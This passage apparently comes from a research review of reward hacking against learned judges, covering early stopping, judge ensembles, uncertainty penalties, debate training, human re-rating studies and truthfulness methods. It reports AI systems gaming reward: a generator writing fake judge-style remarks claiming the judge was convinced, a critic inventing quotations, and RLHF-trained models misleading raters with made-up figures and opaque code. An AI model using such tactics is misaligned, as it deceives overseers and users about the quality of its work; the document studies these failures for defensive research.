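Grading against an answer key doesn't depend on a judge's preferences, but it has a narrower flaw. Cobbe and colleagues point out that some solutions reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and these are counted as correct.

### Stopping at the peak

If quality rises and then falls as optimisation increases, the obvious remedy is to stop at the peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* presents HedgeTune, a procedure that uses a sample of answers with both judge scores and true scores to calculate the setting at which quality peaks.

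Soft best-of-*n* draws *n* answers and returns one at random, with probabilities proportional to e<sup>λ*u*</sup>, where *u* is an answer's percentile on the judge's score. At λ = 0 the judge's score has no effect, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-*n*. The best value of λ makes the covariance between true quality and *u* zero among the answers the method returns. Raising λ improves average quality until that point, because higher-scoring answers are still better on average, and lowers it afterwards, because they are worse.

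In a synthetic test, the researchers generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and built a judge that was exactly right except on the top 5%, where it reversed the order. With about 50 or more draws, soft best-of-*n* with the best λ achieved roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-*n*. They then trained 44-million-parameter judges on a gold judge's labels, using 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. In some runs, a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. Where over-optimisation appeared, tuning *n* or λ avoided it. When a judge's scores conflict with true quality across the whole range, the best λ is 0.

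The paper also introduces best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of answers instead of a fixed number. When scores are expressed as percentiles, it comes within 0.007 nats of the optimal KL-penalised distribution with the same average score. Developers can use it to imitate various strengths of reinforcement learning without retraining the generator each time. But it has the same target as reinforcement learning, so it is just as capable of over-optimising.

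### Several judges at once

Another remedy scores each answer with several judges, called an ensemble, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with a gold judge of seven billion parameters. They trained five small judges on identical data, varying only the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the examples, and tried three ways of combining the scores:

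- the average
- the lowest of the five
- the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance among the five

The last two are conservative, since an answer needs broad agreement to score well. Suppose a flawed answer has a 20% chance of fooling any one judge. If the judges err independently, it fools all five only 0.03% of the time, and otherwise the lowest score exposes the flaw. If they all make the same mistakes, the chance of fooling all five stays at 20%.

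With best-of-*n* up to 12,500 draws, neither conservative rule led to any over-optimisation. Using the average did when a quarter of the training labels were wrong, as they might be with human raters who disagree. The final gold score was about 30% higher than with a single judge when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the conservative rules reduced over-optimisation but prevented it only when Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. With a single judge, preventing it required a weight of 0.2, which lowered quality considerably.

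Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less encouraging conclusion using human preference data. At each model size, they pretrained five language models from scratch, differing only in their random seeds, and fine-tuned each into five judges. The 25 judges of each size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. The largest judges agreed with human preferences about Reddit summaries 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two judges from different pretraining runs chose different winners in best-of-16 more than half the time. Judges from the same pretraining run shared its errors and overrated each other's winners.

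Ensembles built from different pretraining runs therefore worked better than ensembles like those of Coste and colleagues, and both beat single judges, but neither eliminated reward hacking. Summaries optimised for factual accuracy became too short, summaries optimised for quality became too wordy, and a dialogue assistant overused stock answer formats. All the judges in each ensemble gave higher scores to outputs with these flaws. Eisenstein and colleagues had no answer key and measured quality partly with a larger judge trained on the same data, but the flaws are visible in the text.

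The difference in design probably explains much of the disagreement. Human labels can contain a bias that every judge learns. In Coste and colleagues' experiment, the gold judge both supplied the labels and defined quality, so a bias in the labels could never count as an error. The remaining errors were largely random variation between judges, which an ensemble is good at removing.

If each judge's error has variance 1 and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of *k* judges has an error variance of ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*. With ρ = 0.5, five judges reduce the variance to 0.6, and no number of judges can bring it below 0.5. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that with unbiased judges the true reward approaches its optimum at a rate of 1/√*k*, but that shared errors keep it from reaching that optimum. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly warns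 that adding correlated judges increases the number of votes without a matching increase in information.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) provides good evidence that averaging the verdicts of models from different developers isn't enough to solve this. It trained a generator on GSM8K, using as the reward the average verdict of four models: Qwen (which was also the generator), Llama, SmolLM and Mistral. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it declined while the reward kept rising. The experiment leaves open whether taking the lowest verdict would have worked.

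### Penalising unfamiliar answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* uses one judge and tries to detect when an answer is too unusual for it to score reliably. A small second network learns to predict the judge's internal activations, using the generator's ordinary answers as training examples. On familiar kinds of answer it predicts them well, and on unfamiliar ones badly. The method subtracts this prediction error from the judge's score:

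cautious score = *r* − λ × (prediction error)

where *r* is the judge's score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Huang and colleagues' pessimistic algorithm limits how far the whole distribution moves, whereas this method penalises each answer separately.

The researchers used a three-billion-parameter Llama generator and OASST, the small judge that had also failed in Huang and colleagues' tests. They trained the second network on GSM8K alone, then tested it on the harder benchmarks MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard. Each table cell gives the highest accuracy at any *n*, followed by the accuracy at *n* = 512, both in per cent.

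| Benchmark | Judge alone | Penalty alone | Judge and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

Caution nearly eliminated the fall on GSM8K and reduced it elsewhere. But the penalty alone, which picks the most ordinary-looking answer, did almost as well on GSM8K and better on the other two benchmarks. Most of the benefit came from avoiding strange answers, and using this judge made results worse overall on the harder benchmarks.

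Some of the gain may also come from formatting. The prompt specified that the final number should follow four hash marks. On one problem in the paper, the answer that the judge ranked first out of 1,000 was long and wrong, and did not use this format. With the penalty, it fell to 996th. On a different problem, the penalty raised a short, correct, properly formatted answer from 976th to first. A method that favours typical formatting could raise measured accuracy without improving the arithmetic.

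Accuracy also depends on the strength of the penalty, which ranges from 0 (the judge alone) to 1 (the penalty alone). On GSM8K at *n* = 512, accuracy was 72.5% with a setting of 0.2 and 81.0% with 0.8. A developer could not tell from the judge's scores which setting to choose. A more accurate prediction network worked less well, apparently because it also predicted the activations for unusual answers and so failed to flag them.

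### Adding an opponent

In debate, the judge sees an argument against the answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported the most thorough test so far in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style maths problems using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where a prompted language model supplies the reward. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. On its own, it solved about 67% of the held-out problems. The model being trained started slightly below that and soon overtook the judge, so a weaker model was supervising a stronger one.

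In the baseline, the generator writes a solution, the judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct, and the generator's reward is the share of favourable votes. In debate, a critic reads the solution and writes a short critique before the judge votes. If the generator's reward is *r*, the critic's is 1 − *r*. The same model plays both roles, with different prompts, and learns from both. A third version trains the generator directly on the answer key, to show roughly what a perfect judge could achieve. The other two versions don't use the key in training.

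With the judge alone, reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. Kenton and colleagues also found that the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the answer key dropped steadily. The generator had learned to add remarks written as if by the judge or a critic, such as a statement that the judge was convinced. At 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such remarks, and by 60% of the way, nearly all did. Over the run, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

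The generator had not trained on any of the problems used for these measurements, so its tricks transferred to new questions, and they transferred better than its mathematical skill did. The gap between reward on training problems and on new ones was much smaller with the judge than with the answer key, and training on a fifth of the data widened the difference between the two gaps. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are the same from question to question, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. If so, testing on new questions with the same judge offers no protection against these tricks, since the judge's score rises there too.

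With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed there.

| Training signal | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the judge alone and the answer key, or about 45%. The absolute gain is small, but the comparison favors the baseline, whose 72.6% is its accuracy at the best stopping point. Only someone with the answer key could identify that point, and a developer without the key would probably train past it and do worse.

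The 45% figure is imprecise because it comes from only three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because their calculation treats several answers to the same question as independent. The debate runs also used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the generator to solve problems. Slower training could therefore account for some of the delay in reward hacking, and a baseline trained equally slowly would make the comparison cleaner.

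### The critic plays to the judge

The critic also found ways to exploit the judge. One version of its prompt instructed it to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded anything, because its reward depended only on the judge rejecting the solution. It pointed out steps the generator had skipped, but also quibbled about ambiguous wording. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them.

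The length of the critiques caused the most trouble. In early experiments with no limit, critiques grew until the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for longer text. In a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed in such runs. The researchers therefore penalised critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, but did not limit the critic's hidden reasoning. Results were similar at all three limits. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training without such restrictions would probably end in judge hacking. However, a short critique may leave too little room to explain a subtle error.

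Brown-Cohen and Kenton partly defend a dishonest critic. Only the generator's first answer is used after training, so they say the critic can act like a defence lawyer who argues the case regardless of guilt, as long as this makes the generator more accurate. The results give them some support, since accuracy held up even though the critic exaggerated. But they describe the critic's capital letters and claims of "irrefutable" flaws as a failure to live up to that ideal.

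The benefit of debate evidently depends on details of the set-up. With the weakened judge, letting the generator reply to the critique improved both the judge's reliability and the generator's accuracy, nearly matching ordinary debate with the normal judge. Replies didn't help with the normal judge. When the critic didn't train alongside the generator, the generator did no better than the baseline. Asking the judge to compare two solutions instead of marking one led to faster reward hacking, and making the generator write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy. Kenton and colleagues also describe a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues, on easier maths problems, in which debate raised accuracy but hacking by the critic got worse.

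### What each remedy assumes

| Remedy | Main assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | true scores exist for a representative sample | the prompts, generator or judge change after calibration |
| Ensemble | at least some judges don't share the error | the labels or pretraining give all of them the same bias |
| Caution | the judge errs mainly on unusual answers | a false answer looks ordinary, or a good one looks strange |
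| Debate | a critic can expose an error in terms the judge will accept | the judge responds more to rhetoric than to the error |

Early stopping is the only method that explicitly requires knowing the right answers, but the others depend on them indirectly. Someone has to choose the strength of the caution penalty, the rule for combining judges and the word limit for the critic, and in these experiments the answer key or gold judge showed which choices worked. The debate results changed little across three word limits, which is reassuring, but accuracy with the caution penalty varied by almost nine points depending on its strength.

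Early stopping also can't improve the judge. It finds how much optimization against that judge gives the best true quality, whereas an ensemble, caution or debate can raise the quality that optimization reaches. The approaches can be combined, and a developer with a few hundred trusted labels could use those labels to tune any of the other methods.

None of the experiments tested the kind of error that matters most for truthfulness, a false belief that many people share. One example is the claim that coughing can stop a heart attack. A sample of expert-checked answers would reveal that a judge rewards this claim. An ensemble probably wouldn't if all its members had learned from text that repeats it. Caution might even favour the claim, since it would sound ordinary. Debate could work if the critic could identify the claim as false, but the critic would still have to persuade the judge. Kenton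 and colleagues found that a critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was too slow to change its verdict.

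## Studies in which people re-rated the output

Most questions have no answer key, so researchers often test a classifier by asking people to rate the text it guided or selected. People can notice faults that the classifier's training didn't cover. But most of these classifiers are trained on people's ratings, so the people who check the output may make the same mistakes as the classifier.

### Toxic language

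Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tried to stop a 1.4-billion-parameter generator from writing insults, threats and hate speech. They used three methods, separately and in combination:

- removing documents with high toxicity scores from the training data, then training the generator on what remained
- filtering the output, by drawing up to four continuations and returning the first that scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did
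- PPLM, which uses a classifier to adjust the generator's internal state as it writes

Welbl and colleagues used Perspective API, a commercial classifier trained on online comments that people had rated for toxicity, both to filter the training data and to measure the results. For the output filter, they trained a different classifier on another set of rated comments, so that the same classifier wouldn't both filter the output and score it. The two classifiers could still share errors, since both learned from people's ratings of online comments.

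The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 on Perspective API.

| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 44% |
| PPLM | 76% | 25% |
| Strictest training-data filter | 41% | 17% |
| Output filter | 31% | 5% |
| All three | 8% | 1% |

Welbl and colleagues had 49 people rate the text, with at least three ratings for each of 300 continuations per setting. Human ratings of toxicity also fell, and methods with lower Perspective API scores generally had lower human ratings. The raters found the text about as grammatical and comprehensible as before. These ratings are good evidence of a real improvement because nobody used them to filter or steer the output.

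Perspective API's score stopped being useful after the strongest interventions, when raters judged most of the continuations it still marked as very likely toxic to be harmless. Part of the reason is that much less toxic text was left to find, which raises the share of false alarms even if the classifier is no worse than before. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones. If 1,000 of 10,000 texts are toxic, it flags 900 toxic texts and 180 harmless ones, so 17% of its alarms are false. If only 50 are toxic, it flags 45 toxic texts and 199 harmless ones, so 82% of its alarms are false.

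For the generator trained on the most strictly filtered data, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 for toxicity contained the word "gay". Toxicity classifiers tend to associate words for minority groups with toxicity because those words are common in the abusive comments they train on, so they can flag harmless texts that contain them. Lowering the scores further might therefore remove mentions of gay people but hardly any abuse.

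### What the filtered generator could no longer write

Welbl and colleagues measured this kind of damage with the generator's loss, the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens of real text. A higher loss means the generator is less likely to produce such text. The strictest training-data filter removed 78% of the documents, and the generator trained on the rest predicted text about as well as one trained on unfiltered data with less than a third as many parameters.

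Filtering raised the loss unevenly across demographic groups. Before filtering, the loss was almost the same on Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors, at 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised it more on the sentences about women. Text about Hispanic Americans had a lower loss than text about European Americans before filtering, but had the largest increase of any ethnic group. The loss also rose more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in white-aligned English, although the generator was already worse at African-American English.

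These results come from filtering the training data. The output filter produced only small increases in loss, of similar size for every group, but Welbl and colleagues proved that this is weak evidence of fairness. If a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it can't raise the loss per token on a text of *n* tokens by more than

−ln(ε) / *n*

Suppose a filter accepts only 1% of 100-token texts that mention women and accepts everything else. The loss on texts that mention women rises by at most ln(100)/100, or about 0.05 per token, because it is averaged over all the tokens in a text. A filter can therefore suppress whole texts with little effect on the loss.

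Human ratings also showed that the score can overstate a problem. Welbl and colleagues prompted a filtered generator with tweets in two dialects. By Perspective API's scores, the generator was more likely to produce toxic text after African-American English (22% of prompts) than after the other dialect (14%). People who rated 100 continuations for each dialect found similar, very low toxicity in both.

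### A very strict filter for a visible fault

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tested how rare a filter could make one fault, any new injury to a character, in a language model's continuations of fan fiction. The generator, with 2.7 billion parameters, read three sentences and wrote the next one. A classifier with 304 million parameters, trained on passages that contractors had labelled, estimated the probability of an injury. The system drew up to 100 sentences and returned the first that passed, or nothing if none did.

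The researchers set the filter to block any sentence that the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury. They chose this threshold by looking for the strictest one at which people still found the filtered writing almost as good as the unfiltered.

Contractors found injuries in 2,447 of 100,033 new passages, or 2.4%. Ziegler and colleagues tested four versions of the filter, which differed in their training data. Each version missed two or three of the passages with injuries and rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones. With two misses and a 74.5% pass rate for harmless text, the earlier formula for a filter gives about 2.7 injuries per 100,000 accepted sentences.

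That formula slightly misstates the failure rate because it pools the candidates for all prompts. Few candidates pass for violent scenes, so these scenes supply few of the accepted sentences in the pool. In use, the system keeps redrawing for such scenes, so they make up a larger share of its output than of the pool. After correcting for this, Ziegler and colleagues estimated between 2.2 and 4.9 injuries per 100,000, depending on the version, compared with about 2,400 without a filter. These estimates are imprecise because there were so few misses. The upper ends of the 95% intervals range from 5.6 to 10 per 100,000, and they think the true uncertainty is larger.

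Filtering barely reduced quality. On 5,000 prompts, people compared a filtered sentence with an unfiltered one and preferred the filtered one 49.2–49.6% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. A filter can discard many good sentences without harming the output if the generator can easily write another good one, which is often true for stories but less so for factual questions with a single correct answer.

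This is the most encouraging result in this group of studies, but the conditions were favourable. The filter moved the output only about 0.5 nats from the base distribution, a tenth of the divergence at which Cobbe and colleagues' maths verifier began to fail, and nobody trained the generator to get past the filter. The classifier did make serious errors, but on text that the generator seldom wrote. Contractors who deliberately wrote injurious passages to get past the final version succeeded once every 44 minutes on average, without special tools.

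### Answers with evidence attached

Raters who read a passage carefully can usually tell whether a character gets hurt. Checking a factual claim is harder, because the rater may not know the answer. Two early systems therefore made the generator quote its sources, so raters only had to compare the claim with the quotation.

The first of these studies, OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), trained GPT-3 to search the web, collect quotations and write an answer from them. It then trained a judge on about 16,000 comparisons, in which people chose between two answers with references, and used the judge to select the best of 64 answers. People preferred the selected answers to a single unranked answer 68% of the time, and to answers written by people using the same browser 56% of the time.

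In a further test, people preferred WebGPT's answers to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time. Nakano and colleagues removed the citations and gave new contractors only brief instructions, so the raters were less likely to apply the criteria that the judge had learned. But the test still measured preference rather than truth, and Nakano and colleagues didn't directly test whether fabricated details had become rarer in these long answers, because raters found subtle fabrications hard to spot.

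Nakano and colleagues used TruthfulQA as a more direct check on truth. They had people rate the answers because WebGPT's differed too much from those the automatic scorer had learned from. WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. Both figures were higher than for any version of GPT-3 they tested, but lower than the 94% and 87% that a person reached in Lin and colleagues' study. Much of the gain probably came from web search and training on human demonstrations. Nakano and colleagues changed these along with the judge's ranking, so the result doesn't isolate the judge's contribution.

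The second system was DeepMind's GopherCite, which Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. They built it from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. GopherCite used pages found by Google Search to answer questions and supported each answer with one quotation, which the software forced to match the page word for word. A reward model with seven billion parameters, trained on 33,242 human comparisons, ranked the candidate answers.

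Raters then judged whether each answer was plausible (a sensible reply to the question) and supported (the quotation was enough to convince them of the answer). The table gives the percentage of answers rated as both, on 115 short factual questions and 121 questions asking for an explanation. The margins of error are six to eight percentage points.

| Generator and selection | Factual questions | Explanations |
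|---|---|---|
| Trained on good examples, first answer | 50% | 36% |
| Trained on good examples, best-of-64 | 80% | 58% |
| Also trained on the judge's scores, first answer | 61% | 46% |
| Also trained on the judge's scores, best-of-*n* | 75% | 67% |

In the last row, *n* was 64 for factual questions and 16 for explanations. Ranking clearly raised the share of answers that people accepted. But for explanations, people found fewer of the last generator's answers plausible as *n* grew, which may be a mild case of over-optimisation.

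The judge also worked as a filter. When the system replied "I don't know" to the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, the share of the remaining answers that were accepted rose to about 90% for factual questions and 80% for explanations.

### Supported but false

The raters had assessed almost exactly what GopherCite's judge was trained to predict. To check for truth, Menick and colleagues had people rate GopherCite's answers to TruthfulQA in two ways. Raters found 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported when they saw each one with its quotation. They found only 22.4% of the same answers true when they saw the benchmark's lists of correct and incorrect answers instead of the quotation.

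Gopher, answering from a simple prompt without search or a judge, gave true answers 31.0% of the time. GopherCite did worse, partly because it nearly always gave a definite answer. The two were almost equal on the stricter measure of answers that were both true and informative, with 22.2% for GopherCite and 21.2% for Gopher. GopherCite's gains in support therefore brought essentially no gain in truth on these questions.

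GopherCite sometimes backed false answers with quotations that were not meant literally. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters were instructed to reject answers they knew to be false, and their comments suggest that they noticed the problem, but they still marked such answers as supported. Menick and colleagues had not included cases like these in the data they used for training or for checking the raters' work.

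A deeper reason is that the format favours some falsehoods. Few people bother to write that an energy drink can't make wings grow, so the system can find little to quote for the true answer but can quote a slogan for the false one. It did better when asked how much of their brain people use, because many articles debunk the 10% myth. An accurate quotation can also mislead. It may come from a study whose claim several later studies failed to confirm, and a rater who sees only the first study has no way to know.

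TruthfulQA exaggerates the problem for ordinary use, since Lin and colleagues wrote its questions to elicit popular falsehoods. But those are also the questions on which a classifier that judges whether an answer is supported is most likely to reward a false one. WebGPT's much higher score suggests that rewarding reliable sources helps, though the two systems differed in many other ways. Nakano and colleagues told raters to consider how trustworthy each source was, whereas Menick and colleagues passed on whatever the search returned. WebGPT still sometimes failed in the same way as GopherCite. For example, it cited an unreliable page to claim that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

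*Verifiable by Design* (2024) reports a better result from training a seven-billion-parameter Llama chat model to prefer answers that quote trusted text such as Wikipedia. The model scored higher on TruthfulQA, both for truth alone and for truth and informativeness together, although it declined to answer somewhat more often. Quoting from a reliable collection may well avoid some of GopherCite's mistakes. But the scores came from automatic scorers like GPT-judge, which Nakano and colleagues had considered unsuitable for WebGPT's answers. Without human ratings, it's unclear how much of the gain came from more truthful answers and how much from the sober style of an encyclopaedia.

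### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

If a judge learns what people find convincing, training on its scores could make the generator better at convincing people, including when it's wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They chose tasks with known answers so they could compare people's verdicts with the truth before and after training.

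In the first task, a seven-billion-parameter generator received a story and a question about it, chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained the generator against either of two judges, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. People then checked each version's answers to 250 questions, with the story in front of them and three minutes per question.

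In the second task, another generator wrote short programs, and people had ten minutes to decide whether each one worked. Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem, instead of using a learned judge, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests. This reward agreed with human verdicts nearly as well as two people agreed with each other.

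Training changed how people judged the output but barely changed how often it was correct. The last column of the table covers only questions the generator got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | People's error rate | Wrong answers that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judge for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general judge | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
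| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

A general rise in trust can't fully explain these figures. About half the story answers were correct, so if people had become equally more willing to approve right and wrong answers, the errors they avoided on the right ones would have offset those they added on the wrong ones, and the error rate would have stayed the same. But the error rate rose, and for the first judge it ended up higher than random guessing would produce. Most individual raters got worse, so a few gullible people did not cause the result. People also took slightly longer over the programs written after training, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

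Wen and colleagues also trained generators with the true answers as the reward. These generators became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards were the cause, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

### Missing stories in the training data

The paper presented this as the result of a standard training method. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that in their 2026 re-examination, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* For a follow-up project, they ran the original code and reproduced its training result. They then noticed that the trained generator chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

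The code had truncated the stories, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, so the generator saw fewer than 500 tokens of each during training. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the question, and it classified 86–88% of them as insufficient. The judge received only the question, the two options and the generator's argument, without any of the story, so it couldn't check whether the argument was true. Under these conditions, the generator could learn to sound convincing but had little chance of learning to be correct.

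Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general judge, giving both models the full story. They also switched to a newer generator, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original training. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the judge's score rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the failure to learn. The small drop in accuracy during the original training seems to have also depended on the older generator or its prompts.

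According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that the missing information was part of the design, because real supervision also suffers from limited information, and that human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either. This partly justifies restricting what the judge sees, since a rater with three minutes can't read 5,000 tokens and many people who compare chatbot answers check nothing at all. But the earlier human judges had other help, including a tool that marked whether a quotation really came from the story. Busy raters are also no reason to hide most of the story from the generator. The paper mentioned neither restriction, so its readers took the set-up to be ordinary.

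The re-examination leaves much open, as its authors acknowledge. They corrected only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human study. A generator that is right 72% of the time could still produce more convincing arguments for its remaining errors than before, and only human raters could reveal that. The code for the programming task also truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense programs that people find hard to read. Nobody has rerun that experiment without these limits.

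The human results still support the narrower conclusion that, when a judge can't check the facts, training on its scores can produce false answers that also fool people who have the facts in front of them. Nobody knows how often ordinary training does this, and the original figures are probably too high. Chandna and colleagues accept the general danger and say it has already appeared in systems trained on feedback from their own users.

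### What raters can and cannot catch

Raters are most reliable when the fault is visible in the text and has a clear definition. In Ziegler and colleagues' study, two people labelling the same ordinary passage disagreed only 0.4% of the time about whether it contained an injury. Toxicity depends more on taste and context, and Welbl and colleagues' raters agreed only moderately, at 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

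Raters also agree less when someone has optimised the text against a judge. On passages that people had rewritten to get past Ziegler and colleagues' filter, the two labellers disagreed 10.2% of the time. Many of these passages only hinted at an injury, which made them hard for both people and the classifier to label. Raters, like judges, can therefore be less accurate on the output of a heavily optimised generator than on ordinary output.

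Raters in a hurry also rely on shortcuts, and training can remove the signs they look for. Before training, Wen and colleagues' story generator sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which people easily noticed. After training, its arguments were consistent. In one example, it made up figures for the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the rater cited them as a reason to agree.

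The programs changed in a similar way. After training, incorrect ones used fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so people gave up on reading them and relied on a handful of tests. In one case the rater approved a program that passed every test they tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The program written before training failed the first test the rater wrote, though it passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests. A developer checking a few examples by hand would probably have made the same mistake.

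Giving raters more time may help, but giving them better information probably matters more. GopherCite's raters went from accepting most answers to rejecting most of them when they saw a list of correct answers instead of a quotation. Such a list costs money to compile, and it may not exist for new or disputed questions. If raters believe a popular falsehood and have nothing to check it against, adding more raters only makes the wrong verdict look more certain.

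Researchers can measure their raters' accuracy by including answers already known to be true or false. They should repeat this test after optimisation, since the generator's mistakes may have become harder to spot. Few human evaluations can be trusted without it. In Wen and colleagues' story task, people misjudged more than 40% of answers even before the generator was optimised, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

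## Independent tests of methods meant to make models more truthful

Researchers who propose a method for making models more truthful usually also choose the generator, benchmark and judge used to test it. Two 2026 studies instead compared many such methods under common conditions. One covers methods applied while the model generates text, and the other covers fine-tuning on automatic fact-checks.

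### Fifteen ways to steer an answer

Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, tested 15 methods across five models of between one billion and 70 billion parameters. Many of the methods use no separate classifier, so the study bears only indirectly on guided decoding with a judge. They include:

- settings that make sampling less random, such as a lower temperature
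- DoLa, which contrasts the next-token scores from early and late layers of the generator
- contrastive decoding, which subtracts a weaker model's scores from the generator's
- inference-time intervention, which shifts the generator's activations in a direction that a probe associates with truth
- small trained add-ons called adapters
- prompts that ask the model to reason first or to criticise its own draft

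The adapter TRACE-LD comes closest to a judge. It has 2.3 million parameters and learns to adjust the next-token scores of a frozen generator.

Some of these methods had earlier produced large gains on TruthfulQA, but with weak generators. DoLa added about 12 points to a model that started at roughly 25%. Models trained to follow instructions now start much higher. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the main generator in Sun's tests, gave answers that were both true and informative 61% of the time on its own.

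Sun applied six controls. Sun trained the adapters on a different benchmark, HaluEval, so they could not memorise TruthfulQA. Judge models from two families scored the answers, using several wordings of the instructions. Sun compared each method with a simple change of temperature. Sun also compared answers of similar length, set refusals aside, calculated confidence intervals and repeated the evaluation with different random seeds.

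Under looser conditions, TRACE-LD had appeared to gain 7.5 points. With the controls and all 817 questions, it scored 59.1%, compared with 61.1% for the unguided model. It improved 72 answers and made 88 worse. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −4.9 to +1.1 points, so the adapter may have done no harm, but a gain of several points is very unlikely. TRACE-LD also lost 5.8 points on HaluEval, the benchmark that supplied its training data.

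Sun blames the original gain mainly on training data that overlapped with the test questions, but the evidence for this is contradictory. The gain of 7.5 points came from training data with a 27% overlap, yet the same overlap produced a loss of 1.5 points in a separate experiment on the effect of overlap. Sun doesn't say what else differed between the two runs. The controlled result doesn't depend on this explanation, but the cause of the drop from +7.5 to −2.0 remains unclear.

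### The choice of judge

Whether TRACE-LD appeared to improve answers depended on the judge model and its prompt. On a sample of 100 questions, Llama-3.3-70B scored the unguided answers at 59% and the adapter's at 60%, a one-point gain. Qwen-235B scored them at 70% and 49%, a 21-point loss. Giving the Llama judge a more detailed rubric changed its scores to 83% and 80%, a three-point loss.

Nobody rated these answers by hand, so we don't know which judge was more accurate. Part of the one-point gain came from style. The gain shrank to half a point among answers of similar length, and became a loss of 2.2 points when refusals were excluded.

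The adapter's behaviour may partly explain why it didn't help. It changed the generator's choice on 15% of 2,946 tokens, and about half of those changes involved function words such as "the". The changes were spread evenly through the answers, whereas a method that corrected facts would presumably concentrate on words such as names and dates. Sun also tried 43 training configurations, and the share of answers that were both true and informative varied by no more than four points.

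### Caution that looks like truth

Contrastive decoding shows that a method scored for truth alone can seem to improve a model when it has mostly made the answers more noncommittal. As Sun increased the method's strength from 0.1 to 2.0, the share of true answers rose from 84% to 93%, but the share of informative answers fell from 76% to 42%. The share that were both true and informative fell from 66% to 40%.

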